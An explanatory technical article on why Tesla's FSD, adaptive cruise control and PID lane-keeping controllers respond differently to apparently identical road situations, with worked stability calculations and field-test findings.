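# Why a fixed self-driving release behaves differently from drive to drive

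## What stays fixed in a driving release and what does not

A self-driving release is one numbered version of the software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car. Many releases rely on a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Engineers find the multipliers, or weights, by training the network on driving data. When training ends, the manufacturer freezes the weights and sends the release to customers' cars. The weights stay the same until the next update, but some owners report that their car handles the same stretch of road differently from trip to trip.

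One of these reports concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system from the US carmaker Tesla that requires the driver's constant attention. Torque News' *My Rented 2023 Tesla Model Y Had Just Passed Below the Shadows* quotes a forum post in which an owner says version 12.6.4 steered around the shadow of power lines, or possibly a bike-lane marking, on a residential road at 25 to 30 mph. The owner says this had never happened at that spot before and has not happened there since. Nobody has verified the account, and the owner could not tell which mark the car avoided, so the post is no evidence about FSD, but it illustrates the problem clearly. If the software and the road were the same, something else must have differed, and there are only a few things it could have been.

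### From camera frame to command

The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. In a learned controller, a neural network trained on data does this. Each time the cameras deliver new frames, the network's first layers reduce millions of pixels to a much smaller set of numbers, called features, that describe the scene. Later layers combine these with features kept from earlier frames, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is getting closer or what was behind a parked van a second ago. The network also uses the car's speed, the route and the driver's settings. It then issues a command and repeats the process with the next frames. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres a second, so a controller that ran 20 times a second would issue a new command every 67 centimetres.

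The output is commonly either a steering wheel angle or a series of points for the car to pass through, which a simpler controller has to turn into steering. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes ALVINN, an early network that predicted the angle, and ChauffeurNet, which predicts the points.

According to Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, FSD gets its main data from cameras on all four sides of the car, but it also sets its speed using navigation data, posted limits, the speed of surrounding traffic, historical data from other Teslas and a speed profile that the driver selects. Version 14.1.3, from October 2025, brought navigation and routing into the vision network, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2025.32.8.15 Release Notes* (2025). Since then, changing the route has also changed the input to the network that processes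 the images.

Two lines of notation hold all of this:

u_t = F(x_t, s_t; w)

s_{t+1} = G(x_t, s_t; w)

Here u_t is the command at step t. The input x_t is everything the controller receives at that step: sensor readings, the car's own speed, the route and settings. The internal state s_t is what the controller carries over from earlier steps, such as past frames or tracked objects, and the second line updates it for the next step. The weights w have no subscript t because "frozen" means only that they stay the same at every step of every drive until an update replaces them. The input and state change many times a second.

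F can be built in two ways. A modular system splits it into stages that engineers design separately: perception finds the objects, localisation works out where the car is on the road, planning picks a path, and control follows it. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, ran about thirty modules in six layers. An end-to-end system uses a single network trained to turn sensor readings into driving decisions.

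Tampuu and colleagues say that a modular system behaves predictably within its established capabilities and that engineers can trace its faults to a module. But such a system typically reduces each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and the later stages lose whatever the box leaves out. An end-to-end network can use cues that no engineer listed, such as the glow of hidden headlights on another surface, but it produces few intermediate results to inspect when it does something odd. Tesla describes its current driving network as end-to-end, so an owner who wonders whether the car treated a shadow as an obstacle cannot check a list of detected objects.

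Neither design is inherently more random than the other. A controller is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input x and internal state s are the same, and both designs can meet that definition. Determinism describes only the computation, so a deterministic controller may still swerve on Monday and drive straight on Tuesday if x or s differed between the two days.

In an open-loop test, engineers feed a controller recorded inputs and note its commands, which have no effect on the next frame. On the road the controller runs in closed loop, where each command moves the car and so changes what the cameras pick up next. Tampuu and colleagues point out that a network trained to imitate people learns from situations that a human driver brought about, but on the road it meets situations brought about by its own driving. If the human always kept near the centre of the lane, the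 recordings contain no example of recovering from the lane's edge.

### Four explanations for a changed response

Suppose a car passes the same spot twice and responds differently. If its response is u = F(x, s; w), then the input x, the internal state s, or the parameters w differed, or the computation F is partly random and can return different values for the same arguments.

A simple controller illustrates all four with numbers. Let x be a score between 0 and 1 for how much the road surface ahead resembles an obstacle, and let s be a running average of earlier scores. The controller computes 0.8s + 0.2x, swerves if the result exceeds 0.5, and stores the result as the new s. If a car arrives with s = 0.45 and x = 0.6, the result is 0.48, so the car drives straight on.

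If the score rises to 0.8, as it might under a darker shadow, the result is 0.52 and the car swerves. If the score is 0.6 again but the car arrives with s = 0.52 because the preceding stretch was also shaded, the result is 0.536. The car swerves even though the current image is the same one it drove past before. A new release could also lower the threshold to 0.47, and the original x and s, which give 0.48, would then be enough to make the car swerve. With the original threshold, a random error would have to exceed 0.02 to have that effect. The tiny differences that rounding and timing can produce inside a computer would matter only if the result were already almost exactly at the threshold.

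An engineer with the logs can separate the four. The engineer first replays the recording of the swerve several times through the same release, from the same starting state. If the commands differ between replays, the computation is random. If they agree, the engineer can swap one input at a time, for example by pairing the frames of the swerve with the history from an uneventful pass. Comparing the stored weights and other parameters shows whether those changed.

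A driver can only infer from patterns why the car behaved differently. If the cause is a different input, the change tends to follow the light, the weather or the traffic. In a post on the forum Tesla Motors Club, Guerin describes an older test version of FSD that was not slowing for a yellow traffic light while the car's display showed bright green ones. The sun was low, and he notes that it lines up with that road for a few minutes on a few days a year. If he had gone back at noon, he would probably have found nothing wrong.

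A difference in internal state is harder to notice, because its cause lies in the seconds before the odd behaviour. The driver would have to remember which lane the car came from or what had just blocked the view. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, uses such a history. In remarks quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car's predictive model works from "the recent sequence" of the vision network's outputs.

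A change in behavior caused by new parameters should begin with an update and persist. Teslarati's reviewer noticed a possible example within a day of installing version 15. On a left turn he takes every day, the car first steered slightly to the right, which he had never known FSD to do. The timing suggests that the new weights were the cause, but he had seen it only once, and it could equally have been a one-off that can happen under any version. Repeating the turn a few times would have helped distinguish the two.

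Variation caused by randomness follows no pattern, and only a replay can establish that it is random. A release may include such randomness. Musk called the in-car model a "mean-flow" model, and models of that family normally generate their output from a random draw. He did not say whether the steering depends on that draw or whether Tesla fixes it in advance. Tesla's manual warns that from the driver's perspective the behaviour "may appear inconsistent" and tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop, but this fits all four explanations.

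Some failures recur at the same place. In 2025, when the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD and red lights, it wrote that the problem "may be repeatable" because several incidents had occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. In August 2026, the car news site InsideEVs reported on a driver whose car did not slow for a fallen tree at night, and who says he tried the spot three more times with the same result. A fixed F can explain both these repeated failures and the one-off swerve. In the miniature controller, a car that arrives with a result of 0.2 will drive straight on however the light flickers, but one that arrives with 0.48 may not. The Joppa cases would be more informative if we knew how many cars had passed the same light without incident.

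People judge whether conditions are the "same" by looking at the scene, but x contains more than the scene. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch* is a journalist's account, with dashcam footage, of a car on version 14.3.6 that steered for a motorway exit it had already passed. The road was dry and empty, with fresh lines. An error in the route data or the position estimate could explain the late attempt at the exit, but a dashcam records neither, so the footage cannot confirm this.

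A different input is the most likely of the four explanations for the power-line shadow incident, because such a shadow moves across the road all day and fades under cloud. The owner's post does not rule out the other three, or even establish that the car was running version 12.6.4 on the later, uneventful passes.

### Whether the car learned from the last drive

Many owners have a fifth explanation, that the car made a mistake and learned from it. Tesla encouraged this idea early. Fortune (2015) quoted Musk on Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system: "When one car learns something, they all learn it." A later Tesla Motors Club thread, *What does it mean when autopilot is learning*, asks whether this happens inside each car or across the fleet. A member called Knightshade gives the forum's usual reply, that individual cars learn nothing and that Tesla trains a master version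 on data from the fleet and sends the result to everyone. Knightshade adds that if each car trained itself, the company would have to troubleshoot hundreds of thousands of different versions.

Knightshade is anonymous, but Tesla's documents support his account. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* describes FSD as trained on driving scenarios from its fleet of over six million vehicles, with improvements delivered by over-the-air update. The manual also presents software updates as the way the system improves, and it describes no training in the car. Driving data do change w, but this happens at Tesla, and each car receives the new w with a new version number. What Musk said in 2015 is therefore true of the fleet over months, but not of one car from one day to the next.

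People believe that the car learns from corrections partly because a fixed controller can appear to learn. The forum thread proposes a test in which a driver lets one Tesla fail at a hard intersection, corrects it and tries again, then sends a second Tesla to the same spot. Suppose a frozen controller fails there on 3 passes in 10, independently each time. After any failure, corrected or not, the next pass has a 70 percent chance of success, so most drivers who ran the test once would conclude that the car had learned. Five clean passes in a row would still occur by chance 17 percent of the time, and ten about 3 percent. Real passes under the same evening sun are not independent, so even ten clean passes are weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The theory has a further gap in the shadow case, because the owner did not take over and the car had no correction to learn from.

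Since late 2026, Teslas have been able to remember at least one kind of driver preference between drives. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that version 15 slows for speed cameras, but remembers the driver's preference if the driver overrides this twice at the same camera. According to *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the driver cancels the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster speed profile, the system stores the location after the second time, and the driver can delete it later.

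The stored location changes the car's behaviour at one place, under one version, because of earlier drives. But it is an entry in a list, so it can be deleted individually, unlike a single lesson in a set of network weights. In the notation, it belongs to x with the driver's other settings, even though the driver created it with a pedal rather than in a menu.

### What can change under one version number

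The car has been storing more choices of this kind. By software version 2026.2.9, it saved arrival and parking preferences for each destination, according to Tesla's notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9*. In June 2026, Electrek reported that Musk had promised coming releases would remember where owners like to park at home, at the office and at school. Version 15 uses the car's parking history to choose a space. The speed profile is part of the driver's personal profile and carries over from one drive to the next. Speed profiles range from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, which is the fastest and changes lanes most often. Two members of a household can therefore get different lane choices from the same car on the same road.

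Maps change too. Tesla asks drivers to make sure the car has the latest maps, because FSD is more accurate with recent map data. Version 15 also learns routes from the ones other Teslas take, but for now only at the start and end of a trip.

Calibration changes parameters rather than inputs. To steer using a camera's image, the software needs the camera's exact angle, which varies slightly from car to car when they leave the factory. Each car therefore works out its camera angles on the road. According to Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras*, this typically takes 20 to 25 miles, and the car repeats it after Tesla services the cameras and, in some cases, after a software update. Replacing the windscreen also calls for a new calibration. Tesla's instructions for technicians, *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot*, allow for up to 100 miles of manual driving after someone clears the old values, and require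 a check of the vertical angle, or pitch, for some replaced cameras.

A small error in the stored camera pitch can change the estimated distance to a mark on the road. From a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, a mark 50 metres ahead lies 1.6 degrees below the horizon. If the stored pitch is wrong by a tenth of a degree, the same pixel can correspond to a mark 53 metres away. A trained network does not have to calculate distance this way, but it depends on the same relation between pixels and positions on the road. Some lane-keeping controllers also estimate parameters of the car or the road continuously during a drive. The same w can therefore be used with calibration values that differ between cars, or in one car before and after a repair.

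The hardware can change without anyone modifying it. For example, residue builds up slowly on the inside of the windscreen and alters every frame from the front camera, while the weights and calibration stay the same. Version 2026.2.9 added an alert for residue that may impair this camera's view.

The car's computer also matters, because a version name can cover more than one network. The driver who met the fallen tree was running FSD v14.1 Lite, a separate build for cars with older Tesla hardware, so his four passes are weak evidence of how version 14 behaves on a newer computer. Owners often leave out such details when they compare experiences. In InsideEVs' *‘Constantly’: Woman Says Her Tesla Always Cuts Off People In Full Self-Drive*, some commenters who had not seen the problem themselves noted that the driver had never said which version she was running.

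Even investigators can lack this information. In a separate inquiry into crashes in which FSD failed to detect that its view had degraded, or warned the driver too late, NHTSA noted that Tesla had updated the detection software. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had received it.

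## Why one adaptive cruise control law responds differently from case to case

Much of the variation described so far would remain even if the car had no neural network. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), on sale since the 1990s, holds the speed the driver sets and slows down behind slower traffic. A formula with four constants describes how it follows another car. The constants stay the same for the whole drive, yet at the same distance from the car in front, the car can brake on one trip and speed up on the next.

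Carmakers don't publish their ACC software, so researchers work backwards from measurements. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, drove a 2015 luxury electric car behind a lead car and searched for the constants that best reproduced its speed in this law:

acceleration = k1 × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k2 × (leader's speed − own speed)

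### The terms of the law

The gap is the distance from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper, and the standstill gap is that distance when both cars have stopped. T is the time gap in seconds, which the driver changes with the following-distance setting. The desired gap is the standstill gap plus T times the follower's speed, so the first bracket is the gap error in metres. The second bracket is the speed at which the leader is pulling away. The constants k1 and k2 are gains that set how strongly the controller reacts to each bracket.

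In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) give an example with k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.2, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a standstill gap of 10 metres and a short sensor delay. This k1 is several times higher than in the production cars they measured, so the example overstates how sharply a real car corrects its gap.

At 25 m/s (56 mph) the desired gap is 47.5 metres, so an actual gap of 42.5 metres is 5 metres too short. If the leader is also doing 25 m/s, the law commands braking at 1 m/s². If the leader is 5 m/s faster, the two terms cancel and the car holds its speed. If the leader is 5 m/s slower, the braking doubles to 2 m/s². If both cars are doing 20 m/s, the desired gap is 40 metres, so at the same 42.5-metre gap the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

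The control law has no randomness and no internal state. Its only inputs are the gap, two speeds and the driver's setting. Only the speeds differed in these four cases, so the responses would seem inconsistent to a passenger who looked only at the distance to the next car.

### How speed changes grow along a line of cars

Now suppose the leader's speed rises and falls by 2 m/s around its average once every 20 seconds. When the leader slows, the follower brakes only as a difference in speed or gap builds up, so for a while it goes too fast and gets too close. To restore the gap, it then has to drive more slowly than the leader, so its speed drops further than the leader's did.

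Because the law is linear, the follower's speed settles into an oscillation with the same period as the leader's. The ratio between the two swings is

A = √[ (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + ω²(k2 + k1·T)²) ]

where ω is 2π divided by the period. For a period of 20 seconds, ω is 0.314 and A is 1.12, so the first follower's speed swings by 2.24 m/s. If the cars behind it use the same law and settings, each multiplies the swing by 1.12 again, and the seventh follower swings by about 4.5 m/s, or 2.2 times as much as the leader.

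With a period of 9 seconds, A falls to 0.54, because the leader speeds up again before the follower has slowed much. The seventh follower's speed then varies by only about 3 centimetres per second. With these constants, oscillations with periods longer than 14.4 seconds grow from car to car and those with shorter periods die out, so two disturbances of the same size can have opposite effects further back.

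To find the settings at which nothing grows, require A to be at most 1. Squaring and multiplying out gives

k1² + k2²ω² ≤ k1² − 2k1ω² + ω⁴ + ω²(k2² + 2k1·k2·T + k1²T²)

The terms k1² and k2²ω² appear on both sides and cancel. Dividing what remains by ω² and rearranging leaves

ω² + k1²T² + 2k1·k2·T ≥ 2k1

For a very slow oscillation ω² is almost zero, so the other two terms on the left have to reach 2k1 without it. Dividing by k1 gives the condition for no amplification at any period:

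k1·T² + 2·k2·T ≥ 2

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance shrinks from the first car to the last. At a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side of the condition is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, so the example fails. At 2.5 seconds it is 1.25 + 1.00 = 2.25, which is enough, and each car reduces the 20-second oscillation to 0.87 of its size at the car ahead. A longer time gap helps because the desired gap shrinks more when the car slows down, so the car has less of the gap to restore. With the same gains, one press of the distance button could turn a car that amplifies speed changes into one that damps them.

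At 25 m/s, the longer setting increases the gap from 47.5 to 72.5 metres, so a lane of cars 4.5 metres long carries about 1,170 an hour instead of 1,730. Drivers are also unlikely to be offered a setting that long. According to Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, the international standard for ACC recommends time gaps between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds. At 2.2 seconds the example reaches 1.85, which is still slightly too low.

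### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a flat road. On a 3 percent climb, gravity slows a car by about 0.29 m/s². To hold its speed behind a leader at constant speed, the car needs a command of 0.29 m/s² to cancel this. The law produces that command only when the gap is about 1.5 metres (0.29 / 0.2) longer than desired. On an equally steep descent, the car follows about 1.5 metres closer than desired.

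With a k1 of 0.052, the fitted value for one of the production cars, the error would be 5.7 metres. These figures assume that nothing else in the car corrects for the slope. Real controllers may well correct for it, as Gunter and colleagues point out in the electric-car study, and may also depend on engine speed and temperature.

Sensor delay matters more for stability. Measuring and filtering take time, so the controller acts on slightly outdated values for the gap and the leader's speed. In the study of production models, Gunter and colleagues added this delay to the law and estimated it at 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. They capped their search at 1 second, and three of the fourteen fits ended within 0.01 seconds of the cap, so the real delays may be longer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, cite European tests with response times between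 0.6 and 3.7 seconds.

A half-second delay in the readings of the car ahead is enough to change the result of the worked example. The table gives A, the factor by which each car multiplies the swing, with and without this delay.

| Leader's period | T = 1.5 s, no delay | T = 1.5 s, 0.5 s delay | T = 2.5 s, no delay | T = 2.5 s, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
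| 20 s | 1.12 | 1.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 9 s | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

At the shorter setting, a 20-second oscillation now grows by a factor of 6.6 over seven cars, instead of 2.2. The longer setting is now string unstable too, because very slow oscillations grow by about 1 percent per car. The condition derived above is therefore too lenient for a real car.

Real systems also limit how hard they brake and accelerate. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) caps both at 3 m/s² in its traffic simulation, a limit it describes as consistent with the comfort limits of commercial ACC. In the worked example, the control law would command a car that is 10 metres too close and closing at 10 m/s to brake at 4 m/s², but the cap reduces this to 3 m/s². While the cap applies, the gap can keep shrinking without any increase in braking, and the ratio A no longer describes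 what happens.

The formula also requires a car ahead. On a bend, that car can leave the sensor's field of view, and the controller then goes back to holding the set speed. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (Shang and Wang, 2026) combines the two modes in one model. When the road ahead is clear, acceleration is a gain times the difference between the set speed and the car's own speed. When the car is close behind another, the car-following law applies. In between, the model blends the two smoothly around a switching distance that increases with speed.

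If the sensor briefly loses the leader, the car can later brake in a way that nobody in it would expect. Suppose the car is following at 25 m/s with exactly the desired gap, the driver has set 30 m/s, and the gain for holding the set speed is 0.2. If the sensor loses the leader for 3 seconds, the car speeds up to 27.3 m/s and gets 3.7 metres closer to the leader, while the desired gap grows by 3.4 metres because of the higher speed. When the sensor picks up the leader again, the law commands braking at 1.9 m/s², even though the leader has been driving at a constant 25 m/s. On a day when the sensor keeps track of the leader through the bend, the car doesn't brake.

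In Shang and Wang's model, a higher set speed makes the car follow more closely in the same traffic when it is within the blended range, because the pull towards the set speed offsets part of the gap error. Their simulations suggest that a well-chosen switching distance could raise the number of cars a lane carries by up to 58.6 percent, but they have not tested this on a road.

Finally, many systems have a minimum speed. Four of the seven models in the 2019 study switched ACC off below 25 mph, while the other three could brake to a complete stop. Li and colleagues list two more cars that let the driver switch ACC on only above 25 mph but then keep it on down to a standstill. At 20 mph, such a car may or may not be following the car ahead automatically, depending on how fast it was going when the driver pressed the button. Here the controller does have an internal state, a single on-or-off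 value, and a driver who doesn't know the rule could easily mistake the difference for a fault.

### Tests with production cars

In the 2019 study, Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They recorded over 1,200 miles of driving, much of it behind a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, and fitted the law with delay to each model at its closest and furthest distance settings. All fourteen fitted versions of the law were string unstable. If the delay is ignored, their constants give a left side between 0.30 and 0.89 in the condition for no amplification, less than half of the required 2. In simulations with these constants, disturbances grew faster at the closest setting than at the furthest for almost every model.

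They then drove seven cars of the same model, all with ACC on the closest setting, in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car braked quickly to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one in front of it, and by the end of the line the 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph. The last car fell below ACC's minimum operating speed, so ACC switched off and the driver had to take over.

These cars are now eight years old, but later research has produced similar findings. In a 2025 review, Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that current commercial systems are still not string stable, and that the time gap and the response time largely determine how a system behaves. They attribute the slow responses to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride. They also describe an experiment in which Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and lane centring in convoy for almost 500 kilometres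 on public roads. Convoys of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds oscillated, and other drivers kept cutting in.

ACC can also damp speed changes instead of amplifying them. In a 2023 field trial of 100 cars, also covered in the review, a specially trained controller reduced stop-and-go waves. However, most of the ordinary systems that researchers have tested do not damp speed changes.

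The newest road measurements come from Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving*. On a straight, quiet road in Georgia, three electric cars from 2023 and 2024 followed a lead car that ran through a set series of speeds. With ACC on, the variation in speed increased from the second car to the third and again to the fourth in all eight reported comparisons. The variation in the fourth car was 1.15 to 2.2 times that in the second. The second car was a Ford and the other two were Kias of the same model, so the change of model may explain some of the first increase but not the increase between the two Kias.

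Zhu and colleagues were mainly interested in one-pedal driving, a mode in which lifting off the accelerator slows the car strongly by recovering energy through the motor. In these tests, the mode made a difference even while ACC was controlling the car's speed, which drivers would probably not expect. The cars mostly followed more smoothly with it on, and in the gentlest high-speed section the second car's speed varied 29 percent less.

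The researchers drove each combination of settings only once, so part of this difference could be run-to-run variance, the spread of outcomes when a test is repeated under conditions meant to be the same. They also discarded one pair of runs because the two identical Kias kept very different distances. Either someone had left one car on the longest following setting or its GPS readings were off, and the researchers could not tell which from the data.

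In ordinary traffic, other cars cut in, a disturbance that these convoy tests excluded. AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested driver-assistance systems in traffic jams and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles on average (*2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems*, 2025). The most common event was an inadequate response to a car cutting in, and drivers intervened in 179 of the 199 cases.

When a car cuts in, both the gap and the leader's speed in the formula change at once. Suppose the ACC car is travelling at 10 m/s with a desired gap of 25 metres. If another car pulls in 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the formula commands braking at 3 m/s². If that car is 5 m/s faster, the formula commands only 2 m/s². AAA's counts do not show whether the systems braked too weakly under their control laws or detected the other car too late. The same tests included 43 cases of inadequate deceleration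 and 57 in which ACC, lane centring or both switched off.

With positive gains and no delay, a car that follows the control law always settles into equilibrium behind a leader driving at constant speed. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), who tested recent cars for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found one whose ACC oscillated slowly around equilibrium instead. Something the control law omits, perhaps a delay, must cause this oscillation.

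### What can be forecast from the law

Every constant in the worked example is known exactly, but whether the car will brake at the next bridge also depends on what the leader does there. The law does not include the leader's next move, so inspecting the software more closely would not show whether the car will brake.

The control law predicts the follower's motion well once the leader's motion is known. In the electric-car study, Gunter and colleagues fitted the law's constants to the first half of each of nine speed tests, then calculated the follower's speed in the second half from the leader's measured speed. At the closest setting, the calculated speed was typically off by 0.22 m/s and the gap by 1.4 metres. At the furthest setting, the errors were 0.30 m/s and 2.8 metres.

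The fitted law also gives the conditions under which the car switches between amplifying and damping oscillations. According to the analysis, the electric car amplified oscillations with periods longer than about 18 seconds at the closest following setting, but only those with periods longer than about 53 seconds at the furthest. In a simulation of ten such cars behind a leader whose speed oscillated every 31 seconds, the oscillation grew along the line at the closest setting and faded at the furthest, as the analysis predicts.

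A sudden slowdown is harder to classify because it mixes fast and slow oscillations. In a simulation at the furthest setting, a slowdown shrank over the first 15 cars and began to grow again in lines of more than about 30. The fast oscillations die out early, while the slow ones keep growing until they dominate.

The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the law fits the car. Among the 2018 models, a hybrid hatchback braked well but accelerated weakly. The law treats braking and accelerating alike, and its prediction of this car's gap was off by 9.5 metres in the tests with sudden slowdowns. Li and colleagues mention other tests, with two identical Lincolns, in which the best-fitting constants changed with the speed range. This suggests that the production software is not exactly linear and may even be partly random.

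Simulation errors also accumulate along a line of cars. When Gunter and colleagues simulated their convoy from the lead car's recorded speed, the last car slowed to just under 34 mph. In the real convoy, the last car fell below 25 mph and its ACC switched off, which did not happen in the simulation.

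## How speed, road and recent history change PID lane keeping

A PID lane-keeping controller can be as simple as the cruise control law for following the car ahead. It needs only three constants, but unlike that law, it usually also responds to past errors. The same view of the road can therefore produce different steering commands, depending on what the car drove over a few seconds earlier.

The classic design is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Altair's *Feedback PID Steering Controller*, a manual page for simulation software, describes the three quantities it uses: the error between the desired path and the car's position, the integral of that error, and its rate of change. In lane keeping, the error y is the car's distance from the lane centre, here counted as positive to the left. The steering angle δ of the front wheels, also positive to the left,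 is

δ = −(KP × y + KI × ∫y dt + KD × dy/dt)

The proportional term responds to the current error, so a car 20 cm off centre steers back twice as hard as one 10 cm off. On its own, this term would make the car weave forever, because the car still has sideways speed when it reaches the centre and so overshoots. The derivative term steers against that sideways speed, so the car begins to straighten before it reaches the centre.

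The integral term adds up the error over time. If the car sits 5 cm to the right for several seconds, the total keeps growing, and so does the steering to the left, until the offset disappears.

### The same error at two speeds

To find out what a steering angle does to the car, engineers often start with the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that each rolls exactly where it points. Autoware's *Steer Offset Estimator*, a page from the documentation of an open-source driving system, uses this model. The car turns at a rate of v × tan δ / L, where v is its speed and L its wheelbase, the distance between the axles. For small angles tan δ is practically equal to δ. Lateral acceleration is speed times turning rate, so

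lateral acceleration = v² × δ / L

In this example, the car has a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, and its controller has a KP of 0.01 radians per metre, a KD of 0.01 radians per metre per second and, for now, no integral term. When the car is 10 cm too far left and has no sideways speed, the controller steers right by 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees. At 15 m/s (34 mph), this angle accelerates the car towards the centre at 0.08 m/s². At 30 m/s (67 mph), the same angle produces 0.32 m/s², four times as much.

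The controller issued the same command both times. Only the car's response to it changed, and that response determines the next error.

### Delay and the phase margin

A steering correction always comes late because the camera has to capture an image, the software has to process it, and the steering motor has to turn the wheels. Suppose this takes 0.3 seconds. At low speed the car hardly moves sideways in that time, but at high speed a rightward correction can still be pushing the car after it has crossed the centre.

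Engineers measure how much room a controller has left with the phase margin. Imagine the car weaving gently from side to side, with one full weave counting as 360 degrees. The derivative term brings the correction forward within this cycle, because sideways speed peaks before the offset does. The delay pushes the correction back. The phase margin is the difference, measured at the frequency ω at which the controller's correction would reproduce a weave of exactly the same size:

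(v² / L) × √(KP² + KD²ω²) / ω² = 1

phase margin = arctan(KD × ω / KP) − ω × delay

If the margin is positive, the weave dies out. If it is negative, each correction arrives so late that it enlarges the weave.

| Speed | Lateral acceleration for a 10 cm error | Duration of one weave | Lead from derivative term | Lag from delay | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 0.08 m/s² | 5.8 s | 47.5° | 18.7° | 28.7° |
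| 30 m/s | 0.32 m/s² | 1.9 s | 73.4° | 57.7° | 15.7° |
| 40 m/s | 0.57 m/s² | 1.1 s | 80.2° | 99.7° | −19.5° |

The delay is 0.3 seconds in every row, but it takes up more of each cycle as the weave gets faster. At 15 m/s, each swing after a disturbance is about a tenth the size of the one a full cycle earlier. At 30 m/s, it is about a third. With the same constants that worked well in town, the swings stop shrinking at about 35 m/s, and at 40 m/s (89 mph) they roughly double with each cycle.

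The margin can also be expressed as the extra delay the loop could tolerate before becoming unstable, which is 0.46 seconds at 15 m/s but only 0.08 seconds at 30 m/s. A slightly slower steering motor might therefore go unnoticed on a country road but cause visible weaving on a motorway.

In this example, the margin also shrinks at low speed, from a peak of about 30° near 19 m/s to 22° at 10 m/s, because the sideways speed in a slow weave is too small for the derivative term to help much. A 2022 bug report, reposted as Lightrun's *Toyota*, describes prolonged steering oscillation in a 2017 Corolla at 20 to 35 mph under openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. That car used a different control law, so the example above does not explain its oscillation, but the oscillation did depend on speed.

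According to *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023), lag in the steering actuator often leads to oscillation and sometimes to instability. Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026) add that this lag can make lane keeping significantly less safe and that earlier studies often ignored it.

The delay can also vary. *Impact of Network-Induced Delays on Autonomous Vehicle Steering Stability* (2026), by Li, Lu and colleagues, examines steering control that depends on data sent over a communication network. Designing the controller for a realistic, varying delay instead of the average one cut its typical sideways error by more than 54 percent and made it settle ten times faster.

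### Crossfall and curves

Most roads slope slightly to one side so that rain runs off. With a crossfall of 2 percent, gravity pulls the car towards the lower edge at about 0.2 m/s². To drive straight, the car has to steer slightly uphill, and without an integral term the controller can hold that steering angle only while there is an error. The car therefore settles at the error y where KP × y × v² / L equals the pull of gravity.

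At 15 m/s that point is 0.24 metres from the lane centre, and at 30 m/s it is 0.06 metres. The faster car stays closer to the centre because each degree of steering has more effect at higher speed. The same controller also weaves more on a fast road, but a driver who notices only how close the car runs to the kerb could easily conclude that it drives better on the motorway.

These two figures come from a simplified calculation. In a strict kinematic model the tyres never slide sideways, so gravity could not pull the car off course. The calculation therefore adds the pull as a separate acceleration. In a real car, the shift also depends on the tyres.

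Curves require far more steering than crossfall does. On a bend with a radius of 396 metres (1,300 feet), the front wheels must stay turned by about 0.007 radians. If the example controller set this angle from the error alone, the car would run 0.71 metres outside the lane centre. A car 1.85 metres wide has about 0.9 metres on each side when centred in a standard US lane, so this error would leave only about 20 cm between the car and the outer line.

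A practical controller therefore adds feedforward, steering calculated in advance from the shape of the road. Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, documents one version that multiplies the road's curvature by the wheelbase, takes the arctangent to get the front-wheel angle, and multiplies that by the steering ratio to get the steering-wheel angle. The PID terms then only have to correct the errors left by this calculation. But if the curvature estimate is wrong, the car starts with the wrong steering angle before the PID terms have any error to correct.

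### One camera view, two commands

If the controller also has an integral term, with a KI of 0.001 radians per metre-second, that term grows on the sloping road at 15 m/s until it supplies the whole 0.0024 radians needed to offset the crossfall. The car is then back in the centre of the lane.

Suppose the road slopes down to the right and then becomes level. A car reaches the first metre of level road centred and pointing straight ahead. A second car reaches the same spot from a level side road, at the same speed and in the same position. Both cameras have the same view.

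The second car holds its wheels straight, while the first still steers 0.0024 radians to the left, about 2 degrees at the steering wheel with a steering ratio of 16. The first car moves roughly 30 cm to the left within three seconds. Because its accumulated error takes time to unwind, it is still about 10 cm off centre after ten seconds, or 150 metres further on.

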